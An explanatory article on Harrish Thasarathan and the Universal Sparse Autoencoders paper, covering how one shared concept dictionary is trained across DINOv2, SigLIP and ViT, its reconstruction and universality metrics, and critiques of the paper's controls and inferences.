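# Harrish Thasarathan and universal sparse autoencoders across vision models

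## Who Thasarathan is and what problem the work addresses

Harrish (Harry) Thasarathan is a computer vision researcher at York University in Toronto. He is the first author of *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He wrote it with Julian Forsyth, Thomas Fel, Matthew Kowal and Konstantinos Derpanis for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built one numbered list of visual concepts for three different vision models, in which each number is meant to stand for the same concept, such as a dog's face, in all three.

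### Earlier work

Thasarathan worked on generating images before he studied the networks that process them. As an undergraduate at Ontario Tech, where he finished a BSc in 2021, he worked with Mehran Ebrahimi and Kamyar Nazeri on colouring Japanese animation. Software that colours each line drawing separately chooses slightly different colours from frame to frame, which makes the video flicker. *Automatic Temporally Coherent Video Colorization* (Thasarathan, Nazeri and Ebrahimi, 2019) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, and gives both networks the previous colour frame as an extra input. The team trained the networks on 84,000 frames of *Dragonball*. The method reduced the flicker but did not eliminate it. On episodes outside the training set, a standard measure of the distance between generated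 and real images fell from 32.46 for an ordinary GAN to 19.12.

In *Artist-Guided Semiautomatic Animation Colorization*, Thasarathan and Ebrahimi (2020) then let an artist supply colour hints, which they simulated with small patches of averaged colour from the finished frame. The same measure dropped to 8.84. In between, Nazeri, Thasarathan and Ebrahimi (2019) worked on enlarging low-resolution pictures in *Edge-Informed Single Image Super-Resolution*. They treated the missing pixels as gaps to fill in and trained their model on edges as well as on colour and texture. In 2020 and 2021 Thasarathan worked with Faisal Qureshi and Ken Pu on models of human movement in 3D.

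He then moved to York to study under Derpanis, an associate professor there and a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Thasarathan still calls himself a master's student on his homepage, but he dates that degree to 2023 and lists none of his interpretability work, so the page is probably out of date. The 2025 paper lists his affiliations as York and the Vector Institute.

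### Activations and neurons

The models in that paper are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches. The patches in this study measure 16 by 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, yields 196 of them. The network passes the patches through a stack of layers, which mix information between them. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every patch, called the patch's activation, and a neuron here is one position in that list. Thasarathan and his co-authors used only the last layer, where an activation has at most 768 numbers.

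Anyone who has the model can print these numbers out, but interpreting them is harder. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," Fel told Lang (2026) in *A Beautiful Puzzle*. Many older tools produce a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most to a model's answer, but a bright spot over a dog's head doesn't show whether the network picked up on the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle.

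Reading neurons one at a time often fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and usually explain them by saying that a network has more patterns to record than neurons. In an invented example, a network has two neurons and three patterns to record: stripes, fur and wheels. It might record stripes as the activation (1, 0), fur as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is then active for stripes and wheels, and the second for fur and wheels. This arrangement, known as superposition, does little harm as long as the three patterns seldom appear in the same patch. But it means that researchers need to look for directions in the space of activations, without knowing in advance which directions correspond to patterns.

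### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for those directions. It rewrites each activation as a short selection from a long list of candidate concepts, then rebuilds the activation from that selection. Thasarathan and colleagues started from the TopK version:

Z = TopK(W(A − b)), Â = ZD

A is the activation. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from A and multiplies the result by a learned table W, which gives one score for each concept. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, giving the code Z. The dictionary D is a table with one direction per concept. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in Z and adds up the results to get Â, the rebuilt activation.

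In the two-neuron example, let b be zero, let K be 1, and let both W and D hold the directions for stripes, fur and wheels. A patch showing a wheel has the activation (2.4, 3.2). Its scores for the three directions are 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. TopK keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 4), and the decoder computes 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which is the original activation. Although both neurons were active, the only nonzero entry in the code is the one for wheels.

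A real SAE has to learn W, b and D. Training adjusts them to shrink the gap between A and ZD over many patches, and nobody supplies concept names. Because K allows only a few entries per patch, the SAE does best with directions that recur across many images, and researchers hope that people can recognise these directions too. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more concepts than the activation has numbers. In the 2025 paper it has 6,144 concepts, eight times the activation's 768 numbers. To interpret an entry, a researcher looks at the patches that activate it most strongly and proposes a name. Some entries are hard to name, and Thasarathan and his coauthors report a small percentage of these in their own dictionary.

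### Three vision models, three lists

Thasarathan and colleagues chose the paper's three models because they were trained in different ways. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from images without labels. During training, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output across different crops and views of the same picture, and to predict what the teacher computes for patches hidden from the student. SigLIP, from Google, learned from images paired with text. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training makes the encodings of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The study uses only the image network. The third model learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The paper calls this model ViT, which is slightly confusing because ViT is also the general abbreviation for vision transformer, and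 all three models are vision transformers. The models therefore differ much more in training than in architecture.

How a vision model is trained seems to affect how easy it is to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) draws on more than 15,000 human responses about where features of six vision transformers fire and what they represent. Models that learned without labels or from text were consistently harder to interpret than models of the same size that learned from labels. Performance on other tasks made no difference. A researcher who can easily name ViT's concepts may therefore find DINOv2's harder to name.

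SAEs can still be useful on the harder models. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) report that, with DINOv2 features, their best SAE configurations made a text search rank the right video first 2.8 times as often. Thasarathan and his co-authors were concerned with the difficulty that arises when someone trains separate SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT and then wants to know what the three models have in common.

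The concepts in the three dictionaries are hard to match. Their order within an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling the concepts and the dictionary rows in the same way leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Entry 12 in one SAE may therefore correspond to entry 4,000 in another. Comparing the directions does not help either, because the first number in a DINOv2 activation has no connection with the first number in a SigLIP activation, even if both activations contain 768 numbers. The concepts also may not correspond one to one. One SAE might use a single entry for dog faces while another uses separate entries for muzzles and ears. With 6,144 concepts in each SAE, there are nearly 38 million possible pairs between two models.

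### Matching after training

Earlier researchers had dealt with this by studying each model separately and looking for matches afterwards. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) matched individual neurons. They generated 1,600 images with a GAN and compared where in each image the GAN's neurons and those of several other vision models were active. For every neuron they listed the five closest counterparts in the other network, and they kept a pair only if each neuron was on the other's list. They compared the other models through the GAN, so a GAN neuron with such a partner in every other model formed one complete set with its partners. They grouped near-duplicates, such as several neurons that all respond to edges.

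In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to concepts rather than neurons. Kowal and another member of the team, Derpanis, later co-authored the 2025 paper. The team extracted concepts from each of four video models trained in different ways, then searched for matching sets. They found 40 sets common to all four models, including one in the late layers that tracks an object through a video. They also looked at concepts that only two or three of the models shared, and tested some of the object concepts on a standard benchmark for separating objects from their background in video.

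Thasarathan and colleagues make two complaints about this approach. The first is that matching requires heavy filtering or optimization after the models have been analysed, which they think scales badly as models are added. This is plausible, since three models make three pairs and ten make 45, although a hub like the GAN in *Rosetta Neurons* avoids some of that growth. However, they do not measure the scaling, and they give a training time for their own method (about three days on one graphics card) but no time for either of the earlier ones. Model size alone has not prevented neuron matching. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) includes examples of neurons matched across three language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, and across image models of several sizes. Those comparisons involve two or three models at a time, so they don't show whether matching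 scales to large numbers of models.

The second complaint is that matching afterwards does not allow translation between models. Dravid and colleagues describe their matched sets as "translations" between similar neurons, meaning that a neuron in one model corresponds to a neuron in another. Thasarathan and his co-authors want to take a whole activation from one model and compute the activation that another model would have for the same patch. The complaint seems right, because a list of matches cannot do that. It leaves out whatever found no partner, and it does not specify how strongly the second neuron should be active. Their universal sparse autoencoder makes the alignment part of the training, so no separate matching step is needed.

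### The safety motive

Thasarathan and coauthors also want a common list because it could help manage risk. In the introduction, they argue that interpretability research usually takes apart one model for one task, and that managing risk becomes unworkable if every network needs its own analysis while the number of capable networks keeps growing. A common basis for describing the insides of models, they write, "may yield more tractable strategies for managing potential risks". They also cite two regulatory efforts, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The impact statement at the end of the paper repeats the argument about risk and adds transparency and accountability.

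The argument has some force because a shared dictionary could reduce an auditor's work. For ten models with separate dictionaries of 6,144 concepts each, an auditor would have to name 61,440 entries, compared with 6,144 for a single shared dictionary. But this saves work only if an entry named by looking at one model means the same thing in the other nine. The saving is also smallest when the danger comes from something only one model has learned, and an auditor may well care most about such cases.

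These passages have five authors, so they are weak evidence of what Thasarathan in particular thinks about AI risk. The paper does not test the claim. Its experiments measure how well the shared dictionary rebuilds activations and how often the models agree on a concept. None of them uses the dictionary to find a fault in a model or compares how long an audit takes with and without it.

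## How one dictionary is learned for several models

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) has a separate encoder and decoder for each vision model. The models share no weights, only the numbering of the 6,144 concepts. Nothing in the architecture makes entry 12 stand for the same pattern in DINOv2 as in SigLIP, so training has to align the entries across models.

### One training step

Thasarathan and colleagues run the same images through all three models, so each patch has three activations. At each step the training program picks one model at random, here called model i, and encodes a batch of its activations with that model's encoder. Every decoder then rebuilds its own model's activations from this one code:

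Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ)), Âⱼ = ZDⱼ for every model j

The loss, the number that training tries to shrink, is the sum of the three reconstruction errors:

L = ‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of every number in a table. An ordinary SAE has only one of these terms. When the program picks DINOv2, the other two terms measure errors in reconstructing SigLIP's and ViT's activations, which DINOv2's encoder never receives. The encoder must use DINOv2's activation alone to produce a code that all three decoders can turn into their own models' activations.

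An invented case has two models, four concepts and K = 1. The program picks model A, whose encoder turns a patch into the code (0, 3, 0, 0). Entry 2 in A's dictionary is the direction (1, 0), so A's decoder rebuilds (3, 0), while the true activation is (3, 1). Model B's activations have three numbers, and its entry 2 is (0, 1, 1). From the same code, B's decoder rebuilds (0, 3, 3), while the true activation is (0, 2, 3). Each reconstruction is off by 1 in one number, so the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

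Several changes would lower that total. Changing A's direction from (1, 0) to (1, ⅓) would make A's reconstruction exact, and changing B's to (0, ⅔, 1) would do the same for B. A's encoder could also make the entry smaller. If the entry were 2.6 instead of 3, B's error would fall to about 0.72 and A's would rise to about 1.08, for a total of 1.8. Which of these changes happens depends on which weights the program is allowed to adjust.

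### Which weights change

Each training step updates only the encoder and decoder of the model picked for that step. Thasarathan and colleagues chose this as a compromise because encoding and decoding all the models at every step takes too much memory and computation, while picking one encoder and one decoder at random makes training converge slowly. Passing every code through every decoder would require nine reconstructions per step for three models and 100 for ten, whereas their method requires three and ten.

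In the toy case, A's encoder and dictionary change, while B's direction stays at (0, 1, 1) for now. But the program has already computed a gradient for B's dictionary, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each of its weights. Whether the program keeps or clears this gradient affects how the models come to agree. Standard deep learning software adds new gradients to old ones until the code clears them, and the paper's pseudocode doesn't include that step.

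If the program clears old gradients before each step, as is usual, the gradient for B's dictionary is lost. B's decoder then changes only in steps where the program picks B and the code comes from B's own encoder, so it never learns from A's codes. Any agreement has to come through the encoders, with A's encoder learning to produce codes that suit a decoder trained only on B's. If the program instead clears a pair's gradients only after updating that pair, the gradients from A's steps are kept until B's next turn, and B's decoder learns from both models' codes.

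On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues explain that training aligns the encoders and decoders because every decoder must reconstruct from any model's code. This is a fair description of the loss, but if the program clears its gradients in the usual way, this requirement affects only the encoders. The released code would show whether it does, but published accounts of that code do not. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, retrained the method from the released code and list several settings, including a cap on the size of gradients, dictionary directions scaled to a standard length and an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.1, but they do not mention when the program clears its gradients.

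The difference could affect the results. If A's encoder always gave entry 2 half the strength that B's encoder gives it, a decoder trained on both encoders' codes could learn weights between those that suit each one. If the decoder were trained only on B's codes, A's encoder would have to make the whole correction.

Training can also be slow to correct a mismatch in which entries the encoders use. Suppose A's encoder gives the patch entry 2 and B's gives it entry 4. TopK passes no gradient to the entries it sets to zero, so the reconstruction loss cannot directly raise entry 2 in B's code. It can only lower entry 4 until another entry replaces it in the top K. The auxiliary loss may help, since such terms usually give unselected entries some gradient. The loss above does not compare the two codes, so it penalises a mismatch only to the extent that the mismatch worsens a reconstruction.

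### The set-up

Thasarathan and colleagues trained the USAE on the ImageNet training images and kept the validation images for evaluation. They used final-layer activations because earlier work had found that these give better concepts and more accurate estimates of a concept's importance.

The team preprocessed the three models' activations so that one code could represent them all. The loss adds up errors from different models, so a model with larger activations would dominate it. To prevent this, the team standardized each model's activations, using a mean and standard deviation estimated from 1,000 random samples. They also removed the class token, an extra activation in DINOv2 and ViT that summarizes the whole image, because SigLIP has none. DINOv2 cuts an image into smaller patches than the other two models, so the team interpolated its activations onto the others' 16-pixel grid. Otherwise,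 the three activations for a patch would come from slightly different parts of the image.

The team trained a somewhat different model from the one the main text's formulas describe. According to the appendix, the encoder also applies batch normalization, which rescales each score by its average and spread over the batch, and then sets negative scores to zero. The main text uses the Frobenius norm as the loss, but according to the appendix the team trained with an ℓ1 loss, which adds up the absolute sizes of the errors, because this improved both training and the interpretability of the concepts. The two losses agree in the toy case because each reconstruction is wrong in only one place, but a reconstruction that is off by 3 in one place and by 4 in another has a Frobenius error of 5 and an ℓ1 error of 7.

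Thasarathan and colleagues report that the method becomes somewhat sensitive to its settings as the number of models grows, and that they searched over many configurations to find a good one. This weakens their argument that joint training scales better than matching afterwards, because each extra model may require another search as well as a longer training run.

### How well the shared code rebuilds activations

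The main measure of reconstruction is R², the share of the variance in the activations that a reconstruction captures. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average activation for every patch scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

When Thasarathan and colleagues used the shared dictionary to encode and decode ImageNet activations within the same model, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. SAEs trained separately on each model averaged about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two. Sharing a dictionary lowers R² only slightly for DINOv2, but for ViT it raises the share of unexplained variance from about 30% to 41%. Some loss is expected because one set of 6,144 concepts has to represent the activations of three models.

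The team takes DINOv2's high R² as a sign that its features are sparser and easier to decompose. This is possible, but R² also depends on how a model's variance is distributed. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, a dictionary can score well by capturing those and missing much of the rest.

The more distinctive test is cross-model reconstruction, in which the team encoded one model's activation and decoded it into another model's activation for the same patch. Matching features after training could not provide this translation between models. All six cross-model scores were positive, though lower than the within-model scores.

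Still, a positive score means only that the translation beats guessing the average. A stricter test would compare it with a linear map fitted directly from DINOv2's activations to SigLIP's, with no sparse code in between. If that map scored much higher, the dictionary would be losing much of what the two models have in common. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues retrained the method on whole-image activations from DINOv2 together with the image and text networks of another model, CLIP, the score for reconstructing DINOv2's activations from its own code was only 0.11.

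Thasarathan and colleagues also applied the ImageNet-trained USAE, without further training, to DTD, a texture dataset, and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. A concept that responds to sudoku grids and crosswords in ImageNet responded to tiles in DTD, and a zebra-stripe concept responded to both whole animals and close-ups of their coats. In CelebA, a sunglasses concept still responded to sunglasses, and a concept for animals' lower jaws responded to human jaws.

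The authors conclude that the concepts generalise well beyond the training data. The jaw is the best of the four examples, because the concept extends to something its ImageNet examples did not show. Zebras and sunglasses are both ImageNet categories, so those two concepts needed to generalise less. The authors selected all four examples, so they don't show how often a concept changes its meaning on new images.

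### Comparison with separately trained SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues next asked whether the USAE had found the same concepts as an ordinary SAE trained on one model. They compared directions in the two dictionaries by their cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard pairing method, to pair each USAE concept with one concept in the ordinary SAE so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine was above 0.5, meaning the directions were less than 60 degrees apart.

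| Model | Pairs with cosine above 0.5 | Average cosine, all concepts | Average cosine, 1,000 most co-firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0.13 | – |

The paper reports the averages for all concepts as areas under a curve. They are almost certainly average cosines, since 0.13 is about what the closest of 6,144 random directions would reach in a space of 768 dimensions. Random directions in so large a space are nearly always close to perpendicular, and two of them practically never have a cosine of 0.5. Beating the random baseline therefore shows only that the two dictionaries have something in common, which is unsurprising because both rebuild the same activations.

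The last column covers the concepts that most often fire in all three models at once. Thasarathan and his colleagues wrote in their first preprint that the distribution of cosines stayed the same for these concepts, and that 35% of ViT's had cosines above 0.5. But in the published figures, the averages are higher than for the dictionary as a whole, and DINOv2 moves from second place to first. So ordinary SAEs come closer to the most widely shared concepts than to the rest.

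Thasarathan and coauthors infer from the low overlap that joint training discovers concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE, which they call "new shared representations" in the conclusion. They offer a sensible mechanism. A concept that helps reconstruct activations from all three models reduces the total loss more than a concept that helps with only one, so joint training should favour shared concepts. But if this mechanism is right, the new concepts should be among the most widely shared, and the published overlap is higher for those concepts.

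### The missing control

The inference also assumes that a second ordinary SAE, trained on the same model, would have found the same concepts as the first, which research on other SAEs gives good reason to doubt. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Only 42% of the entries had a counterpart in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others. SAEs with the TopK rule, which the USAE also uses, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

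Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Fel and Kowal of the USAE team, found "severe instability" in which identical models trained on similar datasets could produce sharply different dictionaries. The 26% overlap between a USAE and an ordinary DINOv2 dictionary therefore cannot be attributed to joint training without knowing how much two ordinary DINOv2 dictionaries overlap. The USAE paper lacks that comparison, which would not have been hard to add because the team had already trained one ordinary SAE per model and needed only a second.

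Figures from language models cannot establish how much two ordinary vision SAEs would agree if they differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, in which a pair had to reach a cosine of 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. They also found that smaller dictionaries agree more, and the USAE's dictionary is less than a fifth the size of their Pythia ones. Two ordinary vision SAEs with 6,144 concepts might therefore agree on well over 42% at the looser threshold, which would mean that joint training had changed the dictionary. If they agreed on only about 26% for DINOv2, different starting weights would explain the mismatch as well as joint training does.

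The two ordinary SAEs would have to start from different weights. Fel and colleagues proposed to stabilise dictionaries by restricting each direction to a weighted average of real activations, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the improvement to the compared SAEs sharing starting weights. Sharing them in the control would overstate how well ordinary SAEs agree, and so make joint training appear to produce more new directions than it does.

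Paulo and Belrose found that many entries that appeared in only one of their SAEs also had clear meanings, so showing that the unmatched concepts are easy to interpret would not help either. A single run seems to miss many interpretable concepts, and another ordinary run may learn some of them.

Even if joint training changed the dictionary more than new starting weights do, the unmatched concepts might not be new. Two dictionaries can describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose one has the four directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the other has (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but the cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other never exceeds 0.5, so the test would count no matches.

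Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs across many starting weights, models and dictionary sizes. The features that did not reappear from run to run were concentrated in smaller regions of the activation space that did reappear. These features contributed little to reconstruction, while the stable ones accounted for most of it. An unmatched USAE concept could likewise be a different way of dividing up a region that the ordinary SAE already covers. Before calling it new, one would have to check that no small group of the ordinary SAE's entries together represent the same concept.

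## Which concepts are universal and which belong to one model

Every concept in the shared dictionary has an entry in all three models' codes, but the models may not use it equally. For example, DINOv2's encoder might select entry 12 on thousands of patches while ViT's encoder never selects it. Thasarathan and colleagues recorded how often each model uses each concept, and on which patches, to separate universal concepts from those that belong to one or two models.

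### Firing entropy and co-fire proportion

A concept fires in a model when its entry in that model's code for a patch exceeds a threshold. The team counted firings over the patches of the ImageNet validation images. For one concept, let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the number of patches on which it fires in DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, and let pᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) be model i's share of the total. The firing entropy is

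FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where a share of zero adds nothing. Dividing by log 3 keeps the score between 0 and 1. Some invented counts show how it behaves:

| Firings in the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 1 |
| 100, 50, 50 | 0.95 |
| 100, 100, 0 | log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 0.58 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 0 |

The score depends only on these totals. If a concept fired on 100 dog faces in DINOv2, 100 wheels in SigLIP and 100 patches of sky in ViT, its entropy would be 1 even though it never fired on the same patch in two models.

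The co-fire proportion compares the patches themselves. A co-fire is a patch on which the concept fires in all three models. If there are C of them, model i's co-fire proportion is

CFPᵢ = C / Fᵢ

In the example with dogs, wheels and sky, C is 0 and so is every proportion. If the concept fired on the same 100 patches in all three models, every proportion would be 1. Chance produces very few co-fires for most concepts. If a concept fired on a random 1% of patches in each model, only 0.01% of its firings in any one model would coincide with firings in both of the others.

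### How much the models share

The firing entropies have two peaks. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts lie at the peak near 1, which means they fire about equally often in all three models. Thasarathan and coauthors take the other peak, near 0.6, to consist of concepts that fire mainly in two of the models. Counts of 100, 100 and 0 fit that reading, with an entropy of 0.63. But counts of 80, 10 and 10, where one model dominates, give almost the same entropy, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the histogram alone.

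Few concepts score below 0.2 on ImageNet. On the texture dataset DTD, however, the same USAE produced a third peak of concepts that fire in only one model. On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues describe concepts common to every model, concepts shared by a pair and concepts unique to one. The number of concepts unique to one model therefore depends partly on the images used.

The models agree less about individual patches. The team plotted co-fire proportions for the 1,000 concepts with the highest energy, the paper's measure of importance. According to the main text, about the first 100 co-fire 50–80% of the time, while the figure's caption gives 60–80% for the first 200. Either way, the concepts that reliably fire in all the models are a small part of the dictionary. The mean proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for ViT, so when one model fires a concept,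 at least one of the others usually does not.

Thasarathan and colleagues infer from these means that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The means can't establish this, because a co-fire requires all three models to fire. Suppose a concept fires on 400 patches in DINOv2, 300 in SigLIP and 300 in ViT, with 100 co-fires. The proportions are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.33. SigLIP and ViT might also both fire on their other 200 patches, where DINOv2 does not, so that they share 300 patches with each other and only 100 with DINOv2. Or SigLIP's other 200 patches might all be ones where DINOv2 fires and ViT does not, so that SigLIP shares 300 patches with DINOv2 and only 100 with ViT. The proportions are the same in both cases. For a single concept, the number of co-fires is the same for every model, so DINOv2's lower proportion means only that the concept fires on more patches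 in DINOv2. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would show which pairs share more.

### Whether universal concepts are the important ones

A concept's energy measures how much it contributes to rebuilding a model's activations:

Energy(k) = ‖mean(Zₖ) Dₖ‖²

Here mean(Zₖ) is the average of entry k over all patches, including those where it is zero, and Dₖ is the concept's direction in that model's dictionary. Energy is therefore the square of the average entry times the square of the direction's length.

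Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate eight of the 100 concepts with the most energy. Two are colours, yellow and blue, and the blue one picks out individual bottle caps in a checkerboard arrangement. Another responds to thin, wiry objects, and another to a foreground against its background, such as birds against the sky. A "dog face" concept leaves out the eyes, and a "bolts" concept fires on both metal and rubber. The other two respond to animals' open jaws and to the faces of animals in a group.

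The team found a correlation of 0.63 between a concept's energy and its number of co-fires. Among concepts with at least 1,000 co-fires, the correlation rose to 0.89. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

Part of this correlation comes from how often concepts fire. For example, two concepts might both have entries of 2 whenever they fire and directions of length 1, but one fires on 1% of patches and the other on 10%. Their average entries are then 0.02 and 0.2, and their energies are 0.0004 and 0.04. If half of each concept's firings are co-fires, the models agree equally well on both concepts, but the second has ten times as many co-fires and 100 times the energy. Requiring at least 1,000 co-fires does not remove this effect, because concepts above the minimum can still differ greatly in frequency. The minimum is also low, about 0.01% of the 9.8 million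 patches in 50,000 validation images.

A fairer comparison would be between energy and the co-fire proportion, which divides by the number of firings. The plot of the top 1,000 concepts may show this, since the proportions fall gradually along it. The caption doesn't make clear whether the concepts are ordered by energy, in which case the fall supports the team's conclusion, or by co-fire proportion, in which case the proportions would fall regardless of energy.

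A much larger study of 162 models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), found almost no connection between universality and importance. It analysed each model separately, calculating how similar the model's activations were for every pair of 22,248 object images, then summarising these similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension gives each image a score of zero or more, somewhat like a concept that applies to whole images. Its universality is the average similarity between its scores and those of its counterpart in every other model, and its importance is how much worse the summary becomes without it. The correlation between the two was 0.01 over all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within a model was 0.08.

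This doesn't directly contradict the USAE result, because the measures and the scale of the concepts differ. But Mahner and colleagues corrected for the chance overlap between dimensions that are active on many images, whereas a count of co-fires has no such correction. They also analysed each model separately, whereas joint training favours shared concepts and may itself make them account for more of the reconstruction. The correlation may therefore reflect the USAE's dictionary more than the models.

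### Concepts that belong to one model

Thasarathan and colleagues looked for concepts specific to one model by searching for low firing entropy. Those they found in DINOv2 mostly concern space. Some fire for edges and surfaces that run towards a vanishing point, and others for scenes that tilt left or right. Others fire for groups of objects at different depths or for ground that slopes uphill in the background. A few respond to parts of solid shapes, such as the top face or corner of a box and the brim of a dome.

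SigLIP's concepts combine images with text. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", even when only some of the word's letters are visible on a bottle cap or sign. Another responds to musical instruments and written music notes, and a third to the letter C. The team used only SigLIP's image network, so these concepts come from what that network learned about how words look.

Thasarathan and coauthors explain both groups by the models' training objectives. DINOv2 learns to match different views of one picture, so it should favour features that stay the same when the viewpoint changes. SigLIP learns to match images with text, which should lead it to treat a drawn star and the printed word "star" alike. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them by retraining one architecture on the same images with different objectives. The three models also learned from different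 image collections, which could account for some of the differences.

Mahner and colleagues compared models trained with different objectives, with mixed results. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, the dimensions of those trained to classify objects or scenes were the most universal. The dimensions of networks trained on 2D tasks were the least universal, and a network trained to remove noise scored lowest. The objective can therefore affect how much a model has in common with others. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference in universality among nine vision transformers trained on the same collection with text, without it, or with both objectives combined. Neither comparison tested whether a particular objective produces concepts for perspective or for printed words.

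*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) provides further evidence that models like DINOv2 represent depth. It examines concepts in DINO, the family that includes DINOv2, by altering images and observing how the concepts most relevant to depth respond. One group responds to perspective lines and converging structures, much like the USAE's vanishing-point concepts. A second depends on soft shading, and a third on abrupt changes in detail or texture.

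This is evidence that DINOv2 has such concepts, but not that SigLIP and ViT lack them. Perspective might be present in SigLIP's activations but too weak for TopK to keep its entry, or SigLIP's encoder might spread it over several other entries. One could test this by training a simple classifier to detect converging lines from SigLIP's activations alone. If it succeeded, those activations would contain the information even though the USAE's perspective concepts never fire for SigLIP.

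The examples may also be unusually easy to understand. Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what they had in common. The raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. If the USAE's model-specific concepts are similar, an auditor looking for what only one model has learned will often find something hard to name. However, Mahner and colleagues' method cannot separate patterns in superposition, so an SAE might make some of those dimensions clearer.

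### One synthetic image per model

Firing counts show whether models use the same entry, but not whether they respond to the same thing in the image. To look for such differences, Thasarathan and colleagues developed coordinated activation maximization. For a chosen concept k, they synthesize one image for each model:

x*ᵢ = the image x that maximizes Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)

Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the strength of entry k after model i processes image x and its USAE encoder encodes the activations. R is a regularizer that penalizes unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. Without a restriction like this, the search usually ends in noise that activates the concept strongly but that people can't interpret.

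In practice, the team used magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), which replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint. Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and changes only the phases. This prevents the search from filling the image with fine, high-contrast patterns.

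At each step, the program builds an image from the current phases, takes random crops and adds a little noise so that the result does not depend on a few exact pixels. It runs the image through the model and the encoder and reads entry k. It then computes how each phase affects that entry and adjusts the phases to increase it. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps in their own tests. For a USAE concept, the program repeats the search separately for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. The three searches share only the number k, and nothing in the objective makes the images resemble one another.

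The resulting images often show similar things, including curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. Thasarathan and colleagues note that DINOv2's patterns for simpler concepts are much larger than the other models', and that its "curves" concept responds more strongly, especially to large curves. They also note that some models' synthesized images for "brown grass" contain birds, although the heatmaps for real photographs highlight only the grass. They suggest that animals also influence the concept. This makes sense, because by the last layer a patch of grass has received information from the rest of the image, which may include a bird.

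These observations are based on examples that the team selected and named. The team shows one image per model for each concept, so it is unclear how much two searches on the same model would differ if they started from different phases. The larger scale in DINOv2 would be more convincing if it held across repeated searches and many concepts. The team also did not ask other people whether the images helped them understand a concept.

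### What people make of such images

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 participants. Each participant saw synthesized images for one of a network's output units, then two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. Participants did better with MACO than with an older method, which was not significantly better than showing no synthesized images. Participants found ViT harder to interpret than two older networks. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain a network.

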